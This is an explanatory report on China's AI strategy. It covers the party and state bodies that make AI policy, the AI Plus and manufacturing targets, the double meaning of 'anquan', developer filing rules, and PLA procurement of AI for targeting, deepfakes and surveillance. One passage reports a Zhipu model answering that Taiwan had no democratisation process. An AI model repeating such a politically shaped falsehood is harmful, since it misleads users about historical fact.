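# China's AI strategy and its AI safety research community

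## How is AI policy made in China, and what does "safety" mean there?

China's AI strategy is the set of plans, rules, subsidies and purchases through which the Communist Party and the government try to develop and deploy artificial intelligence. The leadership wants AI to raise productivity, strengthen the armed forces and make the country less dependent on foreign technology. The strategy took its present shape in 2017, when the government published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, whose goal is to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. A comparatively small group of Chinese researchers studies how advanced AI could cause severe harm or escape human control. They work in universities, state laboratories, companies and non-profits, and some have close ties to the government.

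Official policy has changed course several times since 2017. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which leaders loosen controls to speed up growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten them when they feel strong. Regulators mostly left the industry alone until 2020. They then fined and investigated the big technology companies until late 2022, and eased off when OpenAI's ChatGPT showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. The release of the DeepSeek-R1 model in early 2025 restored the leaders' confidence, which favors tighter controls, but the economy stayed weak, which favors looser ones. Three turns are limited evidence for a cycle, but the pattern helps explain why the agency with the most say over AI keeps changing.

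### Who decides

The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, heads the ministries. The Communist Party has a parallel hierarchy, with Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee at the top and Party committees inside the state bodies. Matt Sheehan mapped this bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* after Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. He writes that the real political power lies with the Party, but warns that its internal politics are hard to understand from outside and that parts of his account are therefore informed speculation.

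Party leaders steer whole fields of policy through central commissions, whose offices do the daily work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi once led and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now leads. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party revived in 2023 under Ding Xuexiang of the Standing Committee, has its office in the Ministry of Science and Technology. Xi chairs a third commission, for financial and economic affairs. According to Sheehan, the commissions and the State Council give direction and approval, while the bodies below them write almost all the regulations.

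Among those bodies, the CAC is the regulator and has written binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has great influence over funding. After ChatGPT's release, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but nobody announced this role, and Sheehan could not confirm how it works. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles AI in industry and does much of the technical testing, partly through a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The science ministry advises the leadership on where the technology is going and funds large projects, and the commerce ministry handles export controls.

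The order in which agencies sign a document partly shows outsiders how they rank, and Singer and Sheehan say this order affects budgets and careers. The CAC is the first signatory of the 2023 rules on generative AI and the NDRC is the second, ahead of five other agencies. MIIT is the first signatory of a 2026 programme for AI in factories, followed by the CAC and then the NDRC.

Sources disagree even about where the CAC sits in the system. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, puts it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, which would make it mainly a censor. Sheehan says it answers to the cyberspace commission. His account is better supported, because official documents treat the CAC and that commission's office as the same body.

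The armed forces are separate from this civilian arrangement. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and answers to the Party leadership, not to the State Council.

Provinces and cities do much of the spending. After the 2017 plan, they wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and used subsidies to compete for companies and talent. They already had ways to channel the money. According to Singer and Sheehan, governments set up an average of 238 public venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, many in inland areas that private investors avoided. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the arrangement with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Local officials gain from being seen to serve a central government goal, even where their own governments are deep in debt.

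### From a Party text to a factory

China has set its medium-term goals in five-year plans since 1953. The Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts a plan from them, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves it in March every five years. By then the senior Party leadership has largely settled the agenda, according to WilmerHale's *China’s 2026 Two Sessions* (2026). On 12 March 2026 the legislature approved the plan for 2026 to 2030 and passed a law that formalises the planning system, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, described the draft law as making the Party's leadership over planning a legal principle. In *Two Sessions*, a collection of experts' views on the law, senior legislator Zhou Guangquan argues that it places local and sector plans firmly below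 the national one and will curb local deviations.

The goal of using AI in factories shows how the steps fit together and that they do not always come in order. Singer and Sheehan trace the slogan "AI Plus" to the 2024 Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting at which Party leaders set economic priorities. In July 2025 they still called it a "policy meme" because no document had yet assigned tasks to ministries. By then Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, had already announced plans for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

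In August 2025 the State Council turned the "Artificial Intelligence+" slogan into a programme. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is addressed to all provincial governments and ministries. It sets targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035, including the wide use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

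Eight agencies then applied this to manufacturing in a document they published in January 2026. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets a goal of 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. It encourages local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of computing power and AI models, and it assigns work on standards to a few named committees. The agencies also ask local governments to write measures suited to their own conditions and, in the same passage, to keep companies out of "rat race" competition, evidently because they expect the local enthusiasm they are asking for to go too far.

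Cities and companies are responsible for the next steps. By December 2026 the country had more than 30 national pilot bases where firms try out AI applications, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The bases are supposed to turn what works into standards. At one of them, in the eastern city of Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is preparing 20 demonstration uses of AI in industrial software. The city of Chongqing has written its own five-year plan for AI, with industrial agents among its priorities. The central government also keeps adding to the programme. A State Council meeting in October 2026 called for a deeper AI Plus. That same month, MIIT published a plan to bring AI development platforms to more than 20,000 software companies by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

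Almost nothing in this chain obliges a private company to act. Chinese law distinguishes legislation from what lawyers call regulatory documents, and a document's title usually shows which kind it is. "Measures" and "provisions" tend to be legislation, while "opinions" and "notices" tend to be regulatory documents (Library of Congress, 2014).

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
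|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature or its standing committee | Binding on everyone | National Development Planning Law, 2026 |
| Regulation | State Council | Binding on everyone | Network data security regulations, 2024 |
| Departmental rule ("measures", "provisions") | Ministries, the CAC | Binding on those it covers | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Regulatory document ("opinions", "notices") | State Council, ministries, local governments | Directs officials; cannot create penalties or licences without a basis in law | AI Plus opinions, 2025 |
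| Technical standard | Standards committees | Mostly voluntary on paper; compulsory where a rule relies on it | Generative AI security standard, 2025 |

Specialists describe the documents in the fourth row differently. The Library of Congress concluded that they should not have the force of law. Jamie Horsley notes in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* that people in China generally treat them as binding anyway, and that by conservative estimates they number in the millions. Since 2018 the State Council has required officials to check the legality of these documents, and a citizen who sues over an official act can ask the court to review the document it was based on. Ignoring a State Council opinion can end an official's career, but it usually isn't illegal for a company.

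China has no general AI law. Scholars have drafted versions, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that these drafts have no legal effect and that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issue the binding rules, one technology at a time. Scholars and companies can influence those rules. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and output, which no developer could have done. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the version that seven agencies signed that July was much softer.

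### The developers and some terms

Six companies recur in what follows. None of them is a state-owned enterprise.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and belongs to shareholders who trade its stock in New York and Hong Kong.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models; its founders, its employees and outside investors, many of them foreign, own it privately.
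- Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and has a Hong Kong listing; its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company.
- DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, controls it.
- Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, is a start-up in the hands of its founders and investors, Alibaba among them.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models; it came out of Tsinghua University, has state-backed funds among its shareholders and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

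The state can influence these firms even though they are privately owned. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, state entities took board seats at some technology companies. Singer and Sheehan report that after DeepSeek's success, authorities in its home province of Zhejiang began screening investors before they could meet its managers. The authorities do not seem to have needed a published rule to do this.

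These companies compete to build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Several release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This suits local governments, since a province that cannot afford to train a frontier model can adapt a free one. However, the developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Training and running models takes computing power, or compute. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

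Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and the one a speaker chooses can make AGI sound near or remote. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the ultimate goal. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) cites his remark as one sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable, but a company head's ambition is weak evidence of what the Party thinks.

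Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Researchers use "severe risks" mostly to mean loss of control and AI that helps someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

### Two kinds of failure, one word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" (protection from accidents) and "security" (protection from enemies and disorder). CSET's translators choose between the two English words case by case, and sometimes print both. The phrase "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document therefore reflects the translator's choice of word.

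The Chinese regulator would treat a chatbot's straightforward account of how Taiwan became a democracy as an anquan failure. A standard that the CAC released in March 2025 lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and developers must test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions that they update every month. China Media Project examined sample questions written partly by a body that had helped to draft the standard, and found Taiwan's democratisation listed under undermining national unity. When the group put such a question to a Zhipu model, the model replied that Taiwan had no democratisation process at all, which is roughly the kind of answer that would pass.

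If a model guides a user through breaking into a power company's network, that is also an anquan failure, and in both senses of the word, because an attacker has turned the model against the public and its developer failed to make it refuse. According to Sheehan, the CAC focused on political content, which it calls "content security", for most of the past five years, but over roughly the last two it has widened its attention to cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of agents. In September 2025 its standards committee, TC260, and a national cybersecurity centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which includes loss of human control among its risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body.

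The regulator treats both cases as outputs that threaten public order or the state and that the developer should have prevented, and the same office and committee deal with both. Many English speakers would call the first case censorship and only the second a safety issue.

The breadth of the word also lets its meaning change as instructions pass down from the leadership. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi warned of unprecedented risks from AI, and the official summary called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in China #20* described this as among the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. Much the same phrases appear nine months later in the manufacturing programme, but its passages on anquan cover deepfake detection, the protection of training data, attacks on industrial models and false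 output, and do not mention loss of control. An official can therefore fully carry out an instruction on AI anquan without addressing the risks that worry the safety researchers.

Observers disagree about how far the official meaning has moved towards catastrophic risks. Sheehan sees the term taking in international concerns about catastrophe. China Media Project answers that political control still comes first, and its evidence has more legal force, because a company must file its model with the CAC and meet the CAC's standards before it can lawfully launch the model in China. Developers filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. The standard also covers risks that aren't political, and China Media Project grants that some of its risks match international ones. CSET's translation of an earlier TC260 document on generative AI, from February 2024, lists algorithmic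 bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement among the risks. The Framework that Sheehan relies on is a catalogue of risks, and no launch depends on it. But TC260 has set up a working group on AI anquan and is using the catalogue as its plan for new technical standards. If the CAC makes filing depend on those standards as well, companies will have to test for loss of control.

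## What does the Chinese government want AI to do for the economy?

The government mainly wants AI to keep the economy growing while the workforce shrinks. The consultancy Trivium China reports in *The AI Plus initiative*, its analysis of the August 2025 programme, that China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021 and will probably fall by 100 to 200 million by 2050. People over 60 make up about 22% of the population today and may reach 32.5% by 2035. The leadership still wants growth to average at least 4.5% a year until 2035. Trivium thinks China can no longer rely on the cheap labour, exports, urbanisation and housing boom that drove growth for four decades.

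The alternative is to get more out of the workers and machines that remain. Economists use the term "total factor productivity" for the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. For example, a factory's total factor productivity rises if it makes more with the same workers, hours and machines. Xi's slogan for this is "new quality productive forces", and the NDRC has presented AI Plus as a new way to achieve it.

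Official figures show why the matter is pressing. Growth slowed from 5.4% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4.5% in the last, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' annual report, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). Net exports contributed 1.6 percentage points of the year's 5% growth, or nearly a third. The government also expects output per worker to grow faster than the economy as a whole until 2030, which implies that it expects the number of workers to fall.

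The other motive is self-reliance, which predates the American controls on chip exports. In 2017 the State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips and had far too few top researchers. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is the first since the export controls began.

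### The goals on paper

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) contains both the concession about chips and the first national goals for AI. By 2020, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries, and the core AI industry was to grow to 150 billion yuan. By 2025, some Chinese AI was to lead the world, and the core industry was to reach 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry of 1 trillion yuan.

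In *A vision for AI development* (闫, 2026), the state magazine Beijing Review put China's core AI industry at more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025. If the magazine defined the industry as the 2017 planners did, China reached its 2030 target five years early. But the magazine gave no definition, and Global Times, a Party newspaper, uses the same figure for "the core industries of the intelligent economy", which may well include more. In any case, an industry's size is poor evidence that a country has become the world's main center of innovation.

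AI Plus shifted the government's emphasis from building an AI industry to using AI everywhere else. According to Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, the NDRC wrote the plan and the State Council issued it. The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Sheehan notes that it gives little attention to frontier models and focuses on what roughly today's AI can do. Science probably comes first because faster discoveries would help in all the other fields.

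The manufacturing programme of January 2026 has more exact goals. In addition to the 1,000 industrial agents, the eight agencies want three to five general-purpose models used extensively in factories by 2027, along with 100 industrial datasets, 500 typical applications and 1,000 benchmark companies. CSET notes that the two appendices, which cover industries such as aerospace, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors, are unusually detailed. Officials can count all the items in these targets, but that makes the targets easy to meet on paper, because a ministry can certify an agent whether or not it helps any factory produce more.

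EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the plan, devotes one of its eighteen parts to AI, data and computing, with a list of AI uses for each of the six AI Plus fields. The planners want AI to forecast the output of new energy sources and assist diagnosis in local clinics, and they want robots to do jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. The plan mentions AGI in a single clause about exploring paths towards it.

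Yet none of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which the planners want to raise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. These industries include telecommunications and cloud computing, so the share could rise even if AI contributed little. The planners also class this target as "anticipatory", whereas those for grain capacity and carbon emissions are binding.

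### What the 70% counts

The most quoted AI target is therefore absent from the headline list. In its AI Plus opinions, the State Council (2025) called for the "penetration rate" of smart terminals (devices such as AI-enabled phones, computers and robots) and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also said China should have fully become an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035, but it set no numerical target for this goal.

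The opinions don't specify what the rate is a percentage of. The Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), has the character 等 ("such as" or "and so on") after the nouns for terminals and agents, so these are only examples of the applications the rate covers. CSET's translation and the English summary on the government's website, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), both omit 等.

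Foreign readers have made their own assumptions about what the targets are percentages of. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* interprets the first target as AI becoming a daily necessity for over 70% of people in China. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) treats the second as a share of the economy. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with a background in law or policy, whether the rates refer to the six fields or to the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most said the text isn't clear.

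The 70% target for 2027 refers to devices and software. The sentence that sets it doesn't mention people, so "70% of the population" is a misreading. One person may own three such devices, and an agent that schedules deliveries for a steelworks has no individual owner. The mistake is understandable because the best-known Chinese statistic on AI use is a share of the population. A target of 70% of the population would require almost a billion users by 2027.

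Officials could measure progress in several ways, some much more demanding than others. If they counted the phones and computers in use that have an AI assistant, manufacturers could meet the target by building one into every new model and waiting for people to replace their old devices. If they counted companies that use at least one agent, thousands of small firms would have to change how they work. Officials would learn the most about productivity by measuring the share of working time in which people rely on AI, but this would be the hardest to survey. For any of these measures, someone would have to keep the list of devices and software fixed and repeat the same survey each year.

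The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney also found no guidance on measurement, but argues that the tight deadline pushes institutions to start projects now. Sheehan thinks such targets are meant to do this. He describes a "call-and-response", in which the leadership signals that a technology matters and officials, companies and universities do something visible about it in the hope of promotion or profit.

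### Announced money and spent money

The five-year plan lists many ways to support this. Companies can already deduct more from their taxable profits than they spend on research, and the planners want to raise that extra deduction. They also want to make full use of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund to finance young technology firms. Public bodies are to buy computing services and more domestic products. The plan also calls for national AI innovation hubs, pilot bases and "pioneer zones" for new industries, in addition to the vouchers in the manufacturing programme.

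The passages on these instruments don't mention any sums of money. The AI Plus opinions don't appropriate any either, although the State Council promises more fiscal support and "patient" capital. Readers can't work out from these texts how much the state will spend on AI.

Local governments do announce AI spending figures, and Sheehan collected some in 2018, when officials were responding to the 2017 plan. A development zone in Nanjing announced an AI venture fund of 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion at the time) and research subsidies of 5 million yuan for each firm that moved there. The police in Changping, a district of Beijing, spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people on security cameras. Unlike the police purchase, the Nanjing fund was a statement of intent, and its announced size doesn't show how much money reached companies.

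The figures for private investment are closer to real spending, because they record completed deals. Sheehan takes his from ITJuzi, a Chinese investment database.

| Period | Deals in Chinese AI companies | Money invested |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (the peak) | 974 | about $25 billion |
| 2024 | 510 | $8.6 billion |
| 2025, to early September | 507 | $5.7 billion |

AI companies elsewhere in the world raised around $100 billion over the same part of 2025. Singer also reports a fall, to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025. This is hard to reconcile with ITJuzi's figure of $5.7 billion for more than eight months, and the two figures probably cover different kinds of investment. Both writers describe the market before Zhipu's listing in January 2026, which gave investors reason to expect they could sell their stakes.

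Local governments can't easily fill the gap. The housing slump has cut the large income they used to earn from selling land. Sheehan cites an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to about 19% in 2025. Some local governments have stopped paying employees and contractors on time. Richer places, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, have stronger finances, and most of the AI companies are there.

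### How many people and firms use AI

The main count of generative AI users comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that has surveyed internet use since 1997 and reports twice a year. In the preface to *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), which covers 2025, CNNIC thanks the industry ministry and the statistics bureau for their guidance. China Innovation Watch reports the main result, that 602 million people, or 42.8% of the population, had used a generative AI product in the six months to December 2025.

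A year earlier there were about 250 million users, a figure that also appears in the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025). The total rose by 266 million in the first half of 2025, just after DeepSeek's success, to reach 515 million in CNNIC's June count. It rose by only 87 million in the second half. In August 2026 Global Times reported more than 600 million users, which appears to be the December count again.

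Someone who asked a chatbot one question in July still counts as a user in December. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) points out that productivity depends on how people use AI, which a count of users doesn't measure.

The most recent figure for industry, from the same Global Times article, is that more than 30% of manufacturers "above designated size" have adopted AI. In Chinese statistics, that phrase means industrial firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, so the figure excludes small workshops, where adoption is likely to be slowest. The article attributes the figure only to "data" and doesn't say what counts as adoption, so a company with one smart camera on a production line might qualify. The examples in state media are narrow but believable. A visual system at the appliance maker Midea's factories now inspects products as fast as the line makes them, and the clothing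 brand Semir produces design images in 30 seconds.

None of these figures includes agents, although the 70% target covers both terminals and agents, and agents are this year's priority. The government work report of March 2026 called for faster adoption of terminals and agents, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Li (2026) writes in *China's digital push accelerates* that the annual report had never mentioned agents before, and quotes a senior industry ministry official who expects large-scale use to begin this year. The NDRC has also published a roadmap for terminals and agents, which MLex's *China lays out plan to boost smart terminals, AI agents* describes as an attempt to balance fast innovation with practical concerns.

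### Waste, weak demand and jobs

The call-and-response method is wasteful, and everyone involved seems to know it. If each city starts its own AI fund and research park, many will duplicate one another. Sheehan compares some of the results to bridges that lead nowhere. But he thinks a campaign can be worthwhile despite its failures if the technology is useful enough, and that this was true after 2015, when the "Internet Plus" programme encouraged a wave of start-ups in mobile payments and online services. The State Council is more worried about waste this time. According to Trivium, its AI Plus opinions treat wasteful investment as a risk to the whole programme and call for better assessment of state investments in AI.

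AI is also harder to install than a payment or delivery app. A restaurant could join a delivery platform in an afternoon, but a hospital needs months or years to fit an AI model to its records, rules and equipment. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them among ordinary firms. Trivium partly agrees, citing a 2022 survey in which only 4.5% of executives at state-owned enterprises said their digital transformation was meeting expectations. These are the firms that the state can most easily order to adopt AI. Sheehan disagrees with Ding about the past, saying that China spread earlier technologies very well, but he expects the old method to work less well now that public and private money are both short.

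Weak demand is a more basic objection, and the planners themselves call the mismatch between strong supply and weak demand "acute". AI in factories mostly adds to supply. If households don't buy more, greater efficiency will mean lower prices, more exports or fewer workers. The government's answer is that people will spend more to buy AI products, and it is promoting smart glasses, companion apps and household robots. These may sell well, but a family that buys an AI phone will often just be replacing an old one. The plan also proposes higher incomes, a higher minimum wage and better social security, which seem more likely to raise consumption.

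Job losses have only recently become a serious topic in Chinese AI policy. In one sentence of the AI Plus opinions, the State Council asked officials to assess AI's effects on employment and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. Sheehan had not previously seen a document of that rank address the issue directly. Taxi drivers in Wuhan had already protested against Baidu's driverless cars, and Sheehan had heard rumours that the NDRC had commissioned a major study.

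China's ageing workforce only partly answers this objection. Ageing will leave the country short of workers in the 2030s, but Singer puts youth unemployment at more than 17% in 2025, and AI may take over junior office work well before the shortage arrives. An unemployed accounting graduate also cannot easily take over a retired welder's job. Singer's later article, *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, suggests that China could be the first country to face these problems on a large scale, and that other governments should study how it copes.

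Sheehan expects documents like the AI Plus opinions to have most of their effect within about two years, so by late 2027. He doubts the opinions will speed up AI adoption much. If AI does spread quickly, he would credit an economic recovery, easier technology and the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs. His view will be hard to test, because adoption was already rising fast before the State Council acted.

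### Leadership or supremacy?

Foreign commentary often describes these policies as a bid for supremacy, which would mean that China wants to lead every other country in AI and keep them behind it. The 2017 plan comes closest to this among official texts. It calls for building a "first-mover advantage" and "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", and it aims to make China the world's primary AI innovation center, a position only one country can hold.

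The newer texts set more modest goals for China's global rank. The five-year plan aims for "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science and technology, which allows for equals. The manufacturing programme calls for an AI industry "firmly ranking among the highest in the world". It also calls for two or three globally influential "ecosystem-dominating enterprises", meaning companies that others build their products around. The Chinese word translated as "dominating" (主导) can also mean "leading", so the phrase may be less aggressive than it sounds in English.

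Foreign summaries tend to make the five-year plan's language stronger. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" with a bid to lead the world in AI and quantum technology. EUCLERA translates the measures as "unconventional", and the sentence lists chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, which the plan describes as critical fields and weak links in China's supply chains. AI appears separately, under frontier research, so the promise is mainly about ending dependence on foreign suppliers. The MIT FutureTech article does report a change of mood, however, with the researcher Meicen Sun recalling that five years ago Chinese policymakers still worried about falling too far behind the United States.

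Singer calls AI Plus China's "latest strategy for winning the AI race", and Sheehan predicted that American politicians would cite its targets as proof of a plan "to dominate us". Trivium reads the plan as a race against ageing and slow growth, with international competition only part of the motive. Trivium's reading fits the documents better, because most of what the State Council asks for, such as AI in clinics, farms and city planning, would be worth doing even if China had no rival.

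Official denials are weak evidence of the government's aims. In Beijing Review, 闫 accuses unnamed countries of "tech-hegemony thinking" and presents China's approach as cooperative, but a state magazine would print that whatever the leadership intended. The wording of the goals is better evidence, and it supports describing the economic aims as leadership and self-reliance. The best argument for a stronger word is still the 2017 goal, which has a 2030 deadline.

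## What does China's military want from AI, and what has it bought?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) mainly wants to use AI to find enemy forces sooner and decide faster how to respond. Its public purchases fit that aim, but most are small and experimental, and outsiders can rarely tell which of the resulting systems soldiers use.

Official texts divide the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization introduces advanced machinery, informatization connects it through networks and data, and intelligentization builds AI into weapons, command and planning. Xi told the Party congress in 2017 to speed up the third stage, and the 2019 defence white paper and the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 also addressed it. Bresnick (2024) found in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had still published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and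 he considers the vagueness deliberate.

PLA doctrine holds that the side with better information wins, so a military must gather and use information while stopping the enemy from doing the same. Two operational concepts build on this. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an opponent by striking the things that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. In "multi-domain precision warfare", it would use AI to find an opponent's weak points and hit them.

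A battle at sea might go as follows. A satellite picks up a faint shape on the water, and software sharpens the image and matches it with radar and radio signals. Another program identifies the ship, predicts its course and suggests which missile to use. An officer approves the strike, and a drone photographs the damage so that an algorithm can estimate whether a second strike is needed. People can do each step without AI, but it takes them much longer.

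Chinese military writers also expect drone swarms to replace many soldiers on future battlefields. The PLA featured unmanned ground vehicles, undersea drones and autonomous combat aircraft in its September 2025 parade, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Another reason the PLA wants machines to help with decisions is that it does not fully trust its officers' judgement.

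### What the PLA asked for

The best public evidence comes from the PLA's own requests for proposals, in which a military buyer describes what it needs and invites companies to bid. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in 2023 and 2024. The CSET team used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals. They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include some data storage and simulators.

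Several buyers wanted software to support commanders. One asked for a system to collect news about certain kinds of events and predict what would happen next, and others wanted to use social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Requests for targeting software mostly concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, although a few buyers also wanted to assess damage after a strike.

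Many of the requests concerned the sea. The PLA worries about American submarines, which are harder to detect than its own, and it asked for algorithms that recognise submarines from sonar data and help torpedoes home in on them. It also wanted models of salinity, water temperature and background noise. A navy needs to know what a stretch of sea sounds like without a submarine in order to detect one there. Much of this work would be just as useful for fishing or weather forecasting.

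The PLA wanted AI to calculate satellites' orbits, work out which way they are facing and detect unusual movements. The requests were short, and the Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean an object that someone is merely observing, so Probasco and colleagues can't be sure how many requests concern attacks.

The PLA uses the term "cognitive domain operations" for efforts to shape what people believe and decide. One buyer asked for a deepfake system that would let operators swap faces and create scenes with synthetic voices, and that included a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Requests also covered deepfake detectors and tools to profile people online in order to influence them.

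Some of the surveillance seems aimed at the PLA's own staff. One request covered recovering deleted data from phones and checking payment records for signs of gambling, which could expose a soldier to blackmail. A request for base security listed over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones. Another request was for a language model to monitor the internet for early signs of an epidemic.

A published request leads to a fielded weapon only if the buyer chooses a supplier, the supplier builds something that works, and a unit trains with it and keeps using it. The CSET team could not tell how many requests got that far. Most had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and trials. None were for major weapons.

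Open records also omit anything the PLA considers secret, probably including its most advanced work. They overrepresent what commercial firms can supply, because one reason the PLA advertises publicly is to reach companies that have never worked with it. Other researchers can't easily check CSET's findings. The documents are no longer online, and CSET withheld citations because of their sensitivity, although it invites readers to ask about its sources.

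The requests show where the PLA thinks it is weak. Its interest in submarines, ships and satellites suggests it is preparing to counter American strengths, above all in a war over Taiwan. That is a serious ambition, but a narrower one than global military supremacy over the United States. Chinese strategists sometimes use bolder language. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve".

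### Who won the contracts

Awards are stronger evidence than requests, since the buyer has chosen a supplier and usually agreed a price. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 to examine how far the PLA now relies on military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007 and Xi made it central to his defence policy. Officials now mention the term less often in public, but the CSET team think the goals are the same.

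The awards went to 1,560 organisations. McFaul and his colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations and examined the 338 that had won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Share of the 338 | Known value of contracts | Share of known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | 12% | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 16% | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |
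| Newer private vendors | 243 | 72% | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |

Most suppliers are private vendors, but state firms earn most of the money. The research institutions' share of the money is probably understated, because 36% of their contracts have no published price, compared with a little over 20% for the other suppliers.

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes radars and command systems, led the state firms with 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, and another 114 went to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities that have long done weapons research. Some universities without formal military ties also won contracts, including Shanghai Jiao Tong with 15 and Tsinghua with seven. One of Tsinghua's contracts was for software that generates false targets for drones, perhaps to test how easily the drones' AI is fooled.

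iFlytek Digital was the only private vendor to win at least 20 contracts, for work that included speech translation and decision-support software. Sichuan Tengden won six, but it has also sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001. This is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. Tengden's founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company. McFaul and colleagues count a company as private, or "nontraditional", if it doesn't report state ownership on its website, so the category includes firms with close ties to the state.

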